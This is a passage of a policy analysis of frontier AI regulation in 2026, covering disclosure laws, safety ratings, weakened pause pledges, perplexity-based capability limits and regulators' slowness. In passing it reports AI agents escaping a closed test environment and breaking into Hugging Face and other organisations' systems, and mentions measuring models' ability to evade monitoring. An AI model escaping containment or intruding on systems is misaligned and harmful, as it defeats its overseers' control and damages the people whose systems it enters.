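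Outsiders cannot easily judge that distinction, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's assessment to avoid speeding up other developers. A published account of how to accelerate AI research could spread the danger that the threshold is meant to flag, which is a reason to keep the evidence from competitors but not from regulators. However, no US law in force gives a regulator a clear right to demand the evidence.

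### Disclosure of AI-driven research

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that criticised SB 53, proposed a remedy in October 2026 that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The group wants to give the federal government a closer view of such work while the White House's SI Force decides how to deal with developers.

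Much of the relevant information already exists. OpenAI has published some of it, and Anthropic gave METR internal data, including staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A regulator could use a standard form to collect the same figures from every large developer each quarter, and keep the sensitive ones confidential.

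Interpreting the figures would take more work. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, and included about fifteen interviews. A regulator working at the same depth would face the same shortage of skilled people as the auditors do.

### Can the law define recursive self-improvement?

Lorica objects that lawmakers cannot pause recursive self-improvement without defining it. He asks whether it would include a coding agent that improves a training system, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. He distinguishes an AI system that makes a single, limited improvement from one that improves the process for making further improvements. In practice the two overlap. An agent that makes experiments run 10 percent faster, for example, has made a limited improvement that also helps every later experiment.

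A ban would be difficult to define well, because developers already use agents for much of their programming. A broad definition would prohibit ordinary work, while a narrow one would let a company continue as before by keeping a person nominally involved.

Under a disclosure rule, Larkfield could report that agents wrote 80 percent of its training code and chose a third of its experiments, and officials would not have to decide whether that counted as self-improvement. They would need common definitions of "wrote" and "chose", which are much easier to draft than an exact definition of self-improvement.

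A threshold based on the speed of progress avoids the philosophical question but needs a reliable measure, which is hard to get. METR's main index for Anthropic implied a speed-up of 1.9, but reasonable changes to the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. If a law imposed duties at a speed-up of two, a company and its regulator could use the same data to reach opposite conclusions about whether those duties applied. Such a number is more useful for triggering closer examination than for deciding whether a company broke the law.

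Other proposals regulate particular decisions. One would require a developer to evaluate an internal model before using it to build a successor. That rule needs no definition of self-improvement, but Lorica rightly asks who would set the criteria and doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough. Another would bar companies from using a model in their own research until it had been in public use for three to nine months. Lorica doubts that public use would reveal the dangers of giving a model access to a laboratory's research tools. The rule could also encourage companies to release models sooner to start the waiting period earlier.

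Lawmakers could instead require a named person to approve each large training run and any change to the systems that monitor AI agents. An auditor could check the approvals against the company's records. But the requirement is only effective if the person understands what they are approving, which becomes harder as agents do more of the research.

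## Have the rules changed what developers do or slowed them down?

The rules have changed what developers document more than how fast they build. Leading American companies published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but they had frameworks before any law required them. Four companies have weakened their promises to pause development. Capability growth sped up after the first binding rules took effect. The clearest delays of 2026 came from the US executive branch and from OpenAI's decision to stop work after an accident.

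### What developers already did

A framework published in 2026 is weak evidence that a law is working, because the developer may just be continuing its earlier practice. Sixteen companies promised frameworks at Seoul 19 months before SB 53 took effect, and CSIS found that the state bills that became law mostly mirrored industry practice.

The quality of the frameworks is a better test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study linked to the nonprofit SaferAI, scored them in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Many commitments were too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or check whether it had complied. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54 percent.

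Developers also published model reports before the laws required them, though not always on time. Google opened an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a model report about three weeks later. SB 53 now requires the report by the day of release, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 did not exceed its compute threshold, so the reports on them cannot be attributed to the law.

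### Safety ratings before and after

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough comparison over time. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of the evidence was public, but five companies also answered a survey. Each company's overall grade is the average of its grades in the six areas.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework, summer 2026 |
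|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B– |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C– |
| Z.ai | D | D– | D– |
| Alibaba Cloud | D– | D– | D– |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

Only Meta improved, and four companies got worse. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points. These results give little sign that the new laws are working, but the index is an imprecise measure of their effect. It covers matters outside the scope of frontier laws, including military use of AI, which the institute added as an indicator in this edition. The institute also campaigns for stricter rules, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, so the grades partly measure agreement with the institute's views.

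The frameworks themselves are stronger evidence that the laws had an effect. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller versions as American and European deadlines approached. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation and internal deployment, in line with the EU Code's requirement to address harmful manipulation and SB 53's requirement to address internal use. The laws probably influenced these changes, though companies also had other reasons to make them. For example, the reviewers noted that Meta's attitude to risk had shifted after a change of leadership.

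The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that companies lacked independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for safeguards. Six months later, some of their frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-makers. According to the reviewers, xAI's framework did not specify who had the authority to make decisions under it. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its internal governance but sets no minimum standard for it.

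Mistral, a French company that signed the whole EU Code, came last and had no published framework. This may not reflect badly on the Code, which lets a developer give its framework to the AI Office and publish only a summary or nothing at all. Mistral did not answer the survey, so it may have a framework that outsiders cannot see.

The EU's requirement to publish a summary of training data is a cleaner test of whether rules change what developers do, because the Seoul commitments did not mention it. Many developers published a summary after the requirement took effect, which is good evidence that it changed their conduct. But the Commission's letters of August 2026 show that compliance was still patchy a year later.

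External testing is harder to credit to the law. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI used a wide range of external testers, which no US law then required. OpenAI also disclosed that external testing had finished only after broad use inside the company. None of the companies had run trials to measure how much the flagship models in the index help people carry out a dangerous task.

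### Weakened promises to pause

By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause unilaterally. Anthropic had replaced its commitment with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors did. OpenAI's framework allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. One reviewer said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented these changes as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

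The law did little to prevent this. OpenAI made its change in April 2025, before any US frontier statute existed. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to justify such changes publicly, but a company can give as its reason that its competitors have not promised to stop. The EU's AI Office could object to that reason, but its talks with companies are private, so outsiders do not know whether it has.

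SB 53 may even encourage companies to promise less. Breaking a voluntary promise used to cause a company some embarrassment, and now it can also bring a fine of up to $1 million. A company can avoid the fine by making the promise vaguer. The effect is probably small now, because $1 million is very little to these companies and they cite competition as their reason for promising less. Higher penalties would strengthen the effect unless the law also set a minimum standard.

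### Release dates and the pace of development

The known release dates show no slowdown. In 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 about five months after GPT-4.5. In 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, GPT-5.6 nearly five months later in June, and GPT-6 Astra about three months after that in September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, and Mythos 5 two months after Mythos in 2026. Both companies released other models too, so the exact gaps depend on which ones count as major.

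Measures of capability are better evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as in a period that ended in October 2025. The EU's duties began two months before that period ended, and California's began two months after. Models might have improved even faster without the rules, but any slowdown they caused was too small to offset whatever was speeding up progress.

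Some rules probably delay releases. Developers held back a slightly larger share of releases in the EU than in Britain, which has no frontier law. EU privacy and competition law may explain part of that gap, though. In the United States, the best-documented delays came from the executive branch, which kept Fable 5 off the market for 18 days and GPT-5.6 from the general public for about two weeks.

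Rules can delay a model's release without slowing development. Suppose Larkfield, an invented San Francisco company, finishes a model in March, then spends three months on European paperwork before selling it there. European customers wait until June, but Larkfield's engineers can use the model from March, so work on its successor continues. The delay slows development only indirectly, for instance if Larkfield loses revenue it would have spent on chips or moves researchers onto compliance work.

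The June directive against Anthropic may have slowed development directly, because it also barred the company's foreign employees from using Mythos 5 for two weeks. In September, OpenAI voluntarily paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). None of the frontier laws in force had ordered the pause, which OpenAI said came "at a real competitive cost".

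### What compliance costs

There are few public estimates of what frontier rules cost, but a rough calculation suggests the scale. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or a little over half a year's work for one person. At an assumed $500,000 per person per year, ten such assessments a year would cost about $3 million. Adding fifty full-time compliance staff at the same rate would bring the total to about $28 million a year.

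A $28 million programme equals less than 0.3 percent of the nearly $10 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The same programme would cost Larkfield over 4 percent of its $650 million annual revenue. Larkfield could manage with a smaller team, but part of the cost is fixed, which is an argument for exempting small companies.

Delaying a release could cost a developer far more than paperwork. If a new model brought in half of Larkfield's revenue, each week of delay would cost the company about $6 million in sales. A licensing law like the MONITOR Act would impose a delay, but the state laws do not, since a developer can publish its model report on the day of release.

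### The competition argument

Opponents of strict rules often argue that such rules would make the United States lose its lead in AI. The argument has three premises: rules slow American companies, foreign rivals do not slow down too, and losing the lead does more harm than the rules prevent.

The claim that rules slow American companies is weak for laws that mainly require disclosure, which cost little and have not visibly slowed anyone. It is much stronger for laws that would make a company wait for approval or limit how fast its models improve. Supporters of such laws could hardly deny the slowdown, since limits on improvement are meant to cause it.

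The premise that rivals would continue has better support. China's rules require checks before a chatbot's launch but mainly concern its content, and none of the three Chinese companies in the index has published a safety framework. An American law would give them little reason to slow down. But some rivals improve by training on the answers of American models, so they would have less to copy if the leader slowed down. A law that covers every large American developer would also remove the penalty for being the only cautious one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that commercial incentives can produce a "race to the bottom", which a shared rule could limit.

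Whether the American lead matters more than the risk depends partly on how much a rule would reduce that lead. On hacking tasks, the best open-weight Chinese model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in October 2026. Releasing every American model 18 days late would cause a one-time reduction of about a tenth in the public lead. A rule that slowed American development by 20 percent would reduce the lead further each year. After one year, American companies would be 2.4 months behind where they would otherwise have been. If rivals kept their pace, the whole lead would be gone after about two years and eight months.

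A lead in AI is valuable for security. Anthropic could offer Mythos to defenders of computer systems before attackers had anything similar. But American companies' models caused the break-ins of July 2026, and a thief who copied a leading model's weights could eliminate the lead overnight, so rules that require strong security help to protect the lead. Nobody has measured how much risk the existing laws prevent, so their benefit is a matter of judgement. The competition argument does not work against the disclosure laws, because they barely slow anyone. It is a serious objection to a unilateral slowdown, though people who expect an AI catastrophe within a few years will still reject it.

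### Developers' proposals to slow down

In September 2026 the leading companies themselves began to call for slower progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, urged "extreme caution" and expected laboratories to slow down voluntarily (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI*, 2026). A week later Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he was proposing principles for legislation as well as voluntary steps.

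In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry set its own pace. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei made his appeal. A slowdown could suit a company that is ahead. That is a reason to have someone else set the terms, but it does not show that Amodei is wrong about the danger.

Earlier in the summer, the Future of Life Institute had found a practical weakness in similar calls. Companies said they would support a pause only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. They did not say what would trigger or end the pause, or who would decide.

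On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits are meant to keep people in control while AI continues to improve. They could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing.

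Their post does not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, but the proposal restricts nobody until the companies agree on a specific limit and on who will check compliance.

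### How perplexity works

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Testers record the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, and n is the number of tokens. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. A model that always gave equal probability to four tokens, one of them correct, would also have a perplexity of 4. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called *pretraining loss*.

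Perplexity has some advantages over existing thresholds. It keeps falling as models improve, whereas ordinary tests become too easy. It also accounts for better training methods, which can reduce the compute needed for an equally good model to below a threshold but would not change the model's perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a METR commentator called Tenobrus gives this as a reason to prefer perplexity to compute alone. Companies would have to test their models on the same unseen text and adjust for differences in how the models split it into tokens.

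Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but raised three objections to basing a limit on loss. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), gives the details.

- Loss misses what a model learns after its initial training, especially from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
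- A developer could make its loss look worse without making the model less capable, for example by changing how it trains the model.
- A limit on initial training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites Anthropic's reply that laboratories could use a pause in initial training to find better methods and might then jump ahead as soon as the limit rose.

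The comparison of OpenAI's models is strong evidence against relying on loss alone. But Pachocki had proposed limits based on "loss and other measurements", so Kaplan's objections are a reason to choose the other measurements carefully rather than abandon the plan. Kaplan suggests tracking a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers that worry both companies, but they are much harder to measure than perplexity.

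Kaplan also linked the measures to Amodei's proposal that a company wait for some time after training a model that could advance the frontier before using it to develop more powerful AI. This would slow development inside the company, unlike a delayed release. For now, it would depend on companies keeping their word. Of the bills before Congress, the SAFE AI Act would come closest to making such limits legally binding.

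### The lawsuit seeking a halt

Some campaigners have instead asked a court to stop further work on the most advanced models. On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

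Those warnings are evidence that the companies knew of the danger, but knowing about a risk does not by itself make a business practice unfair. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must also show that they lost money or property, which is difficult when the main harm is a possible future catastrophe. A judge may also be reluctant to settle a question that Congress and the state legislature are still debating.

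If the plaintiffs won, the order would apply to training inside the companies, which no frontier law in force has halted. Chinese developers would still be free to continue, so the competition argument would be much stronger against the order than against SB 53.

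## Can rules be made and changed quickly enough?

An official can restrict a new model within hours, but the frontier AI laws passed so far have taken from three months to two years to come fully into force. Developers and officials can update some rules without a legislature, though outsiders then have little say. Even an up-to-date rule achieves little if the regulator has too few experts or does not know what is happening inside the companies.

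### The pacing problem and the evidence dilemma

The *pacing problem* is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert used the phrase as the subtitle of a book they edited in 2011. The threshold of 10^26 operations, set in 2023, is an example, since most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 did not exceed it.

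Singer and colleagues take up the California Report's *evidence dilemma*, the choice between acting early on thin evidence and waiting while the danger grows. The "kill switch" in California's vetoed SB 1047 shows how hard the timing is. Critics called it technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and legislators left it out of the 2025 law. A year later, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Governor Newsom told state agencies to look at kill switches again.

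Evidence about this year's models may be out of date by the time a law based on it takes effect, but a legislature that hurries has less evidence to work with.

### How far capability moves while a law takes effect

Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow over *t* months by a factor of:

2^(t/3.6)

The rate may be a little slower, since growth from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 works out at one doubling every 4.2 months. The table uses both figures.

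| Interval | Length | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 4.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's deadline for publishing a changed safety framework | 30 days | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| SB 53, from signature to start | 3.1 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 times |
| Yearly review of a safety framework | 12 months | 10 times | 7 times |
| Illinois SB 315, from signature to the start of the audit duty | 17.9 months | 31 times | 19 times |
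| New York's RAISE Act, from passage in June 2025 to start | 18.6 months | 36 times | 22 times |
| EU AI Act, from entry into force to enforcement powers | 24 months | 100 times | 52 times |

These figures apply one constant rate to every period, so they show the scale of the problem, not what actually happened. They are also sensitive to small errors. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis moved the doubling time by at most 10 percent, but an error of that size in the 3.6-month figure would mean growth of anywhere from 8 to 13 times over a year.

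Some of the delay is deliberate, because companies need time to prepare. SB 53 could start quickly because it mostly required documents that the leading developers already produced. New York's delay had more to do with politics, because the governor signed the RAISE Act only on condition that legislators amend it. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, describes the result as narrower and less punitive than the version the legislature passed in June 2025.

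### Why risk does not grow at the same rate

A tenfold rise in time horizon does not mean a tenfold rise in danger or usefulness. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) explained that doubling a model's horizon does not double the amount of work it can take over. A better model may need human help half as often, but its remaining failures are probably more complicated and take longer to fix. Some tasks are not worth automating until a model succeeds at least 98 percent of the time.

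Horizons also vary with the kind of task. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves reading a computer screen than for software tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes. Naam argues that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening, because the horizon in OpenAI's internal data grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

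METR's success curve illustrates how longer time horizons could affect the risk from a single attack. Suppose a cyberattack would take a skilled person 40 hours and, for simplicity, that the curve's steepness, *b*, is 1. A model with a four-hour horizon would succeed in 9 percent of attempts, one with a 40-hour horizon in 50 percent, and one with a 400-hour horizon in 91 percent. A 100-fold increase in the horizon therefore raises the chance of success only about tenfold. But longer horizons also make harder attacks feasible, so the total risk could grow faster than the risk from any one attack. The total risk also depends on how many people try and how good the defences are, which time horizons don't measure.

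Given the growth rates in the table, test results from the month a law passes will be of little use for judging the models on sale when it takes effect.

### Ways to update a rule

Legislators knew that their rules would age, and most of the frontier laws include some way to revise them.

| Mechanism | Who acts | How long it takes | Used by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow the developer's own framework | The developer | As long as the developer likes, with publication within 30 days of a change | Yes, repeatedly |
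| California's annual review of definitions | The Department of Technology recommends and the legislature decides | Probably a year or more | No. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027 |
| EU delegated act | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or the member states' governments object | Drafting, then three to six months for objections | Apparently not for the compute threshold |
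| Revision of the EU Code | The AI Office, with outside experts | Nine months for the original | Apparently not |
| New York regulations | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Usually months | No. The act starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Emergency order | In the US, the Commerce Secretary; in the EU, the Commission | Hours in the US case | In the US, once, in June 2026 |

Developers' frameworks change fastest. The latest version of Anthropic's framework, which took effect in July 2026, contains the threshold for AI-driven acceleration that the company said in November it had met. Cotra explains that a doubling in the pace of progress counts only if it is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to growth in computing power. No frontier statute in force has a threshold like this. If a company puts one in the framework it publishes under SB 53, California can hold the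 company to it without passing a new law. But the ease of changing frameworks also allowed four leading developers to weaken their promises to pause.

California's annual review is much slower. Suppose the Department of Technology recommends a lower compute threshold on 1 January 2027, and the legislature passes it that September. The law would normally take effect the following January, so developers would have a year's notice. Time horizons would grow about tenfold in that year. Legislators can make a bill take effect immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote in each house. The governor ordered advice in September 2026 and got it in about two months, but any steps beyond existing law still depend on the legislature.

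The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without new legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, have three months to object and can extend that by three more. EU legislators can also pass a full amendment quickly. They agreed on the Digital Omnibus less than six months after the Commission proposed it, though its best-known effect was to postpone duties.

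New York's office could become the most adaptable of the state regulators. Davis Wright Tremaine describes its rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad. Governor Hochul said in September that the state could also require safeguards such as a kill switch (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office might not be able to require one on its own, because the RAISE Act is mainly about disclosure and a developer could argue in court that a shutdown requirement needs a new statute.

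Emergency orders are quick because they skip most of these steps, but the June directive against Anthropic applied only to that company and set no general rule for the next dangerous model.

### Safeguards that tighten automatically

Another approach is to write a formula into the rules, so that safeguards become stricter as models improve. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts the idea from banking. Banks must hold more capital against riskier assets, and since the 2008 financial crisis regulators have also been able to raise the requirement for all banks during a credit boom. Mehta would apply similar rules to models that companies use internally, starting with a measure of how much harm a misaligned model could do:

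ECAR = C × A × R

ECAR stands for "effective compute-at-risk". C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy and R is its reach into other systems, scored from 0 to 1 relative to the industry's most autonomous and most widely used systems, respectively.

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional San Francisco company, has a model with an effective compute of 1.2 × 10^26 and an autonomy of 0.8. While only a few engineers use it, its reach is 0.1 and its ECAR is 9.6 × 10^24. If Larkfield then connects the model to most of the company's software and its reach rises to 0.5, its ECAR rises fivefold without any further training. Larkfield would have to add safeguards, such as tighter network isolation or an independent evaluation, even if no legislator had noticed the change.

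A second measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to break the model, and gives more weight to independent testers with better access. An hour counts in full if the tester has full access to the model's internals, but as only 0.2 hours if the tester has ordinary access. Mehta also proposes an index of how fast the industry is advancing. If it rose sharply, every major developer would face stricter requirements. The index would measure change over the past few weeks to few quarters, whereas banking rules use cycles of several years.

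The formula would not go out of date as quickly as a fixed threshold, but someone has to choose the numbers. Mehta calls the access weights illustrative, and a developer would benefit from low scores for autonomy and reach. The formula could also underestimate reach. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had confined its models to an isolated environment, so on paper their reach was close to zero until they escaped. Mehta anticipates this by setting a minimum reach for very capable models, but the minimum would have had to be fairly high to make a difference in July.

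Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary trial because neither the Commerce Department's export-control bureau nor the department's testing office, CAISI, can require companies to report AI incidents.

### Too few experts

A regulator can also fall behind because it lacks the people to apply a good rule. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took the equivalent of 27.5 weeks' work for one person. At that rate, the 40 people who work on AI safety at the EU's AI Office could complete about 65 such assessments a year if they each worked 45 weeks and did nothing else.

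They also have a lot of other work, including handling incident reports and corresponding with more than 30 companies. Still, the calculation suggests that 40 people with the right skills could examine the few leading developers closely. Finding and keeping those people is the harder problem, because AI companies want to hire them too.

New York's office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, just over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect. One person would need over six months to do what METR did at Anthropic, and time horizons would more than triple in that time. The state has since added capacity. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, and the office has opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers will also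 pay a share of the office's costs, so its funding can grow with the industry.

Staffing figures for California and CAISI are harder to find. California has divided the work among its emergency office, its technology department and its Attorney General. The federal government has given CAISI more work without clearly giving it more resources. Mehta notes that CAISI's remit shifted in 2025 towards standards and innovation, with evaluations concentrated on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. The June 2026 executive order then gave agencies new work on frontier models but no new money. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, is well staffed but has no power to act on what it finds.

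### Too little information

Better definitions and more staff do not help if officials never learn what has happened, and sometimes an outdated rule is why they don't. OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face intrusion because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Without such reports, legislators have a harder time seeing that the definition needs changing.

At other times the company has evidence that nobody else can see. If California had lowered its compute threshold in 2025, it would have received more model reports, but not the internal data behind METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

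Even published measurements have wide margins. After METR improved its task set in January 2026, the upper limit of its time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the central figure (METR, 2026). At the current rate, models take more than four months to improve by that factor, so an official might be unable to tell whether they passed a particular horizon in March or in July.

Some remedies don't need new legislation. Keshav Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange confidential safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. New York's AI office is part of a financial regulator, so it is well placed to start. California could then learn of an incident soon after a developer reported it to New York under the 72-hour deadline. But the states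 use the same narrow definition of an incident, so at first there might be very few incident reports to exchange.

In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a disclosure rule for AI-driven research, DiMolfetta reported. The rule would fill a different gap, but it would work best with frequent reports. If reports were yearly, officials could be looking at figures from when AI time horizons were a tenth as long.

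### How the main approaches fared in 2026

Supporters of *transparency first* accept that detailed rules will lag and ask for disclosure instead. The American Enterprise Institute report on the three state laws takes this view, as does Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which argues that SB 53 leaves room for experiments while timely disclosures give the state the data it needs. The framework duty has held up fairly well, since a framework can cover risks legislators did not foresee, but the claim about data has held up badly. In the law's first year, the best-known loss of control at a frontier developer did not meet the reporting threshold, and most new Claude models did not need a report.

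Others would rely more on industry. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes a voluntary document from the White House and leading AI companies as a path towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions open. Voluntary agreements are quick. The White House Accord, for example, sets a December deadline for hiring auditors, but a company that misses it faces no known penalty.

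The existing general laws that Lorica prefers to rely on were already in force, which was an advantage in 2026. Attorneys general from states without frontier AI laws could write to OpenAI within weeks of the Hugging Face intrusion. But these laws mostly work after something has gone wrong, which is too late for harms as large as those that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent.

The Carnegie report's answer is *trust but verify*. The best support for it in 2026 came from METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report, which corrected the company's account using evidence the public could not see. But Anthropic had invited the review, and no US law in force would have required one. California's rules so far rely more on trust than on verification. Singer and colleagues say the state will need a response to recursive self-improvement, and that its early choices will shape how it manages risks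 for years. That is a reason to choose carefully, but rules that are hard to change are a poor fit for a technology that changes this fast.

A regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that supervises US brokers under government oversight, might hire staff and rewrite rules faster than a government department. In July 2026, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, said that the industry and the administration could soon agree on this model, and that its success would depend on how they designed it. By early December, the administration had gone no further than voluntary audits.

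People who favour *licensing or a pause* think all of this is too slow. Mowshowitz reads METR's findings as a sign that fully automated AI research could be less than a year away, and lists stopping the companies among the options. If it happens that soon, a law that takes 18 months to start would take effect afterwards. His timetable is worth planning for but too uncertain to rely on, because it extrapolates from one company's progress, which METR could estimate only within a wide range.

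Licensing has an advantage when regulators are slow, because a model stays off the market until they have examined it. But the July break-ins happened during testing, so a licence requirement for release would not have prevented them. A licence for training or internal use might have, if it had required containment. Licensing standards also go out of date, and a regulator short of experts could approve a dangerous model or delay a harmless one. A pause avoids some of these difficulties. OpenAI showed in September that a company can stop training its most capable models at short notice, but nobody has yet shown how to make every competitor stop as well.

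In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capable models to remain widely available whatever regulators do, so they want a broad set of defences centred on society's resilience. They want to reform institutions as well as protect them. If slow clinical trials hold back new medicines, for example, they would ask how to make testing faster and more efficient. The position builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet.

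They are less worried than Mowshowitz about an imminent takeoff. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the agents' papers. That is evidence against fully automated research in 2026, but only weak evidence about hacking, where success is easy to check.

Resilience had mixed results in the break-ins. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had traced it to its own test, and did not need to know which model was responsible or which law applied. But neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by late July had noticed Claude inside their systems. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, and their approach may need that time, because institutions also change slowly. If a hospital takes two years to replace its most vulnerable equipment, time horizons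 will have grown 50- to 100-fold by the time it finishes.
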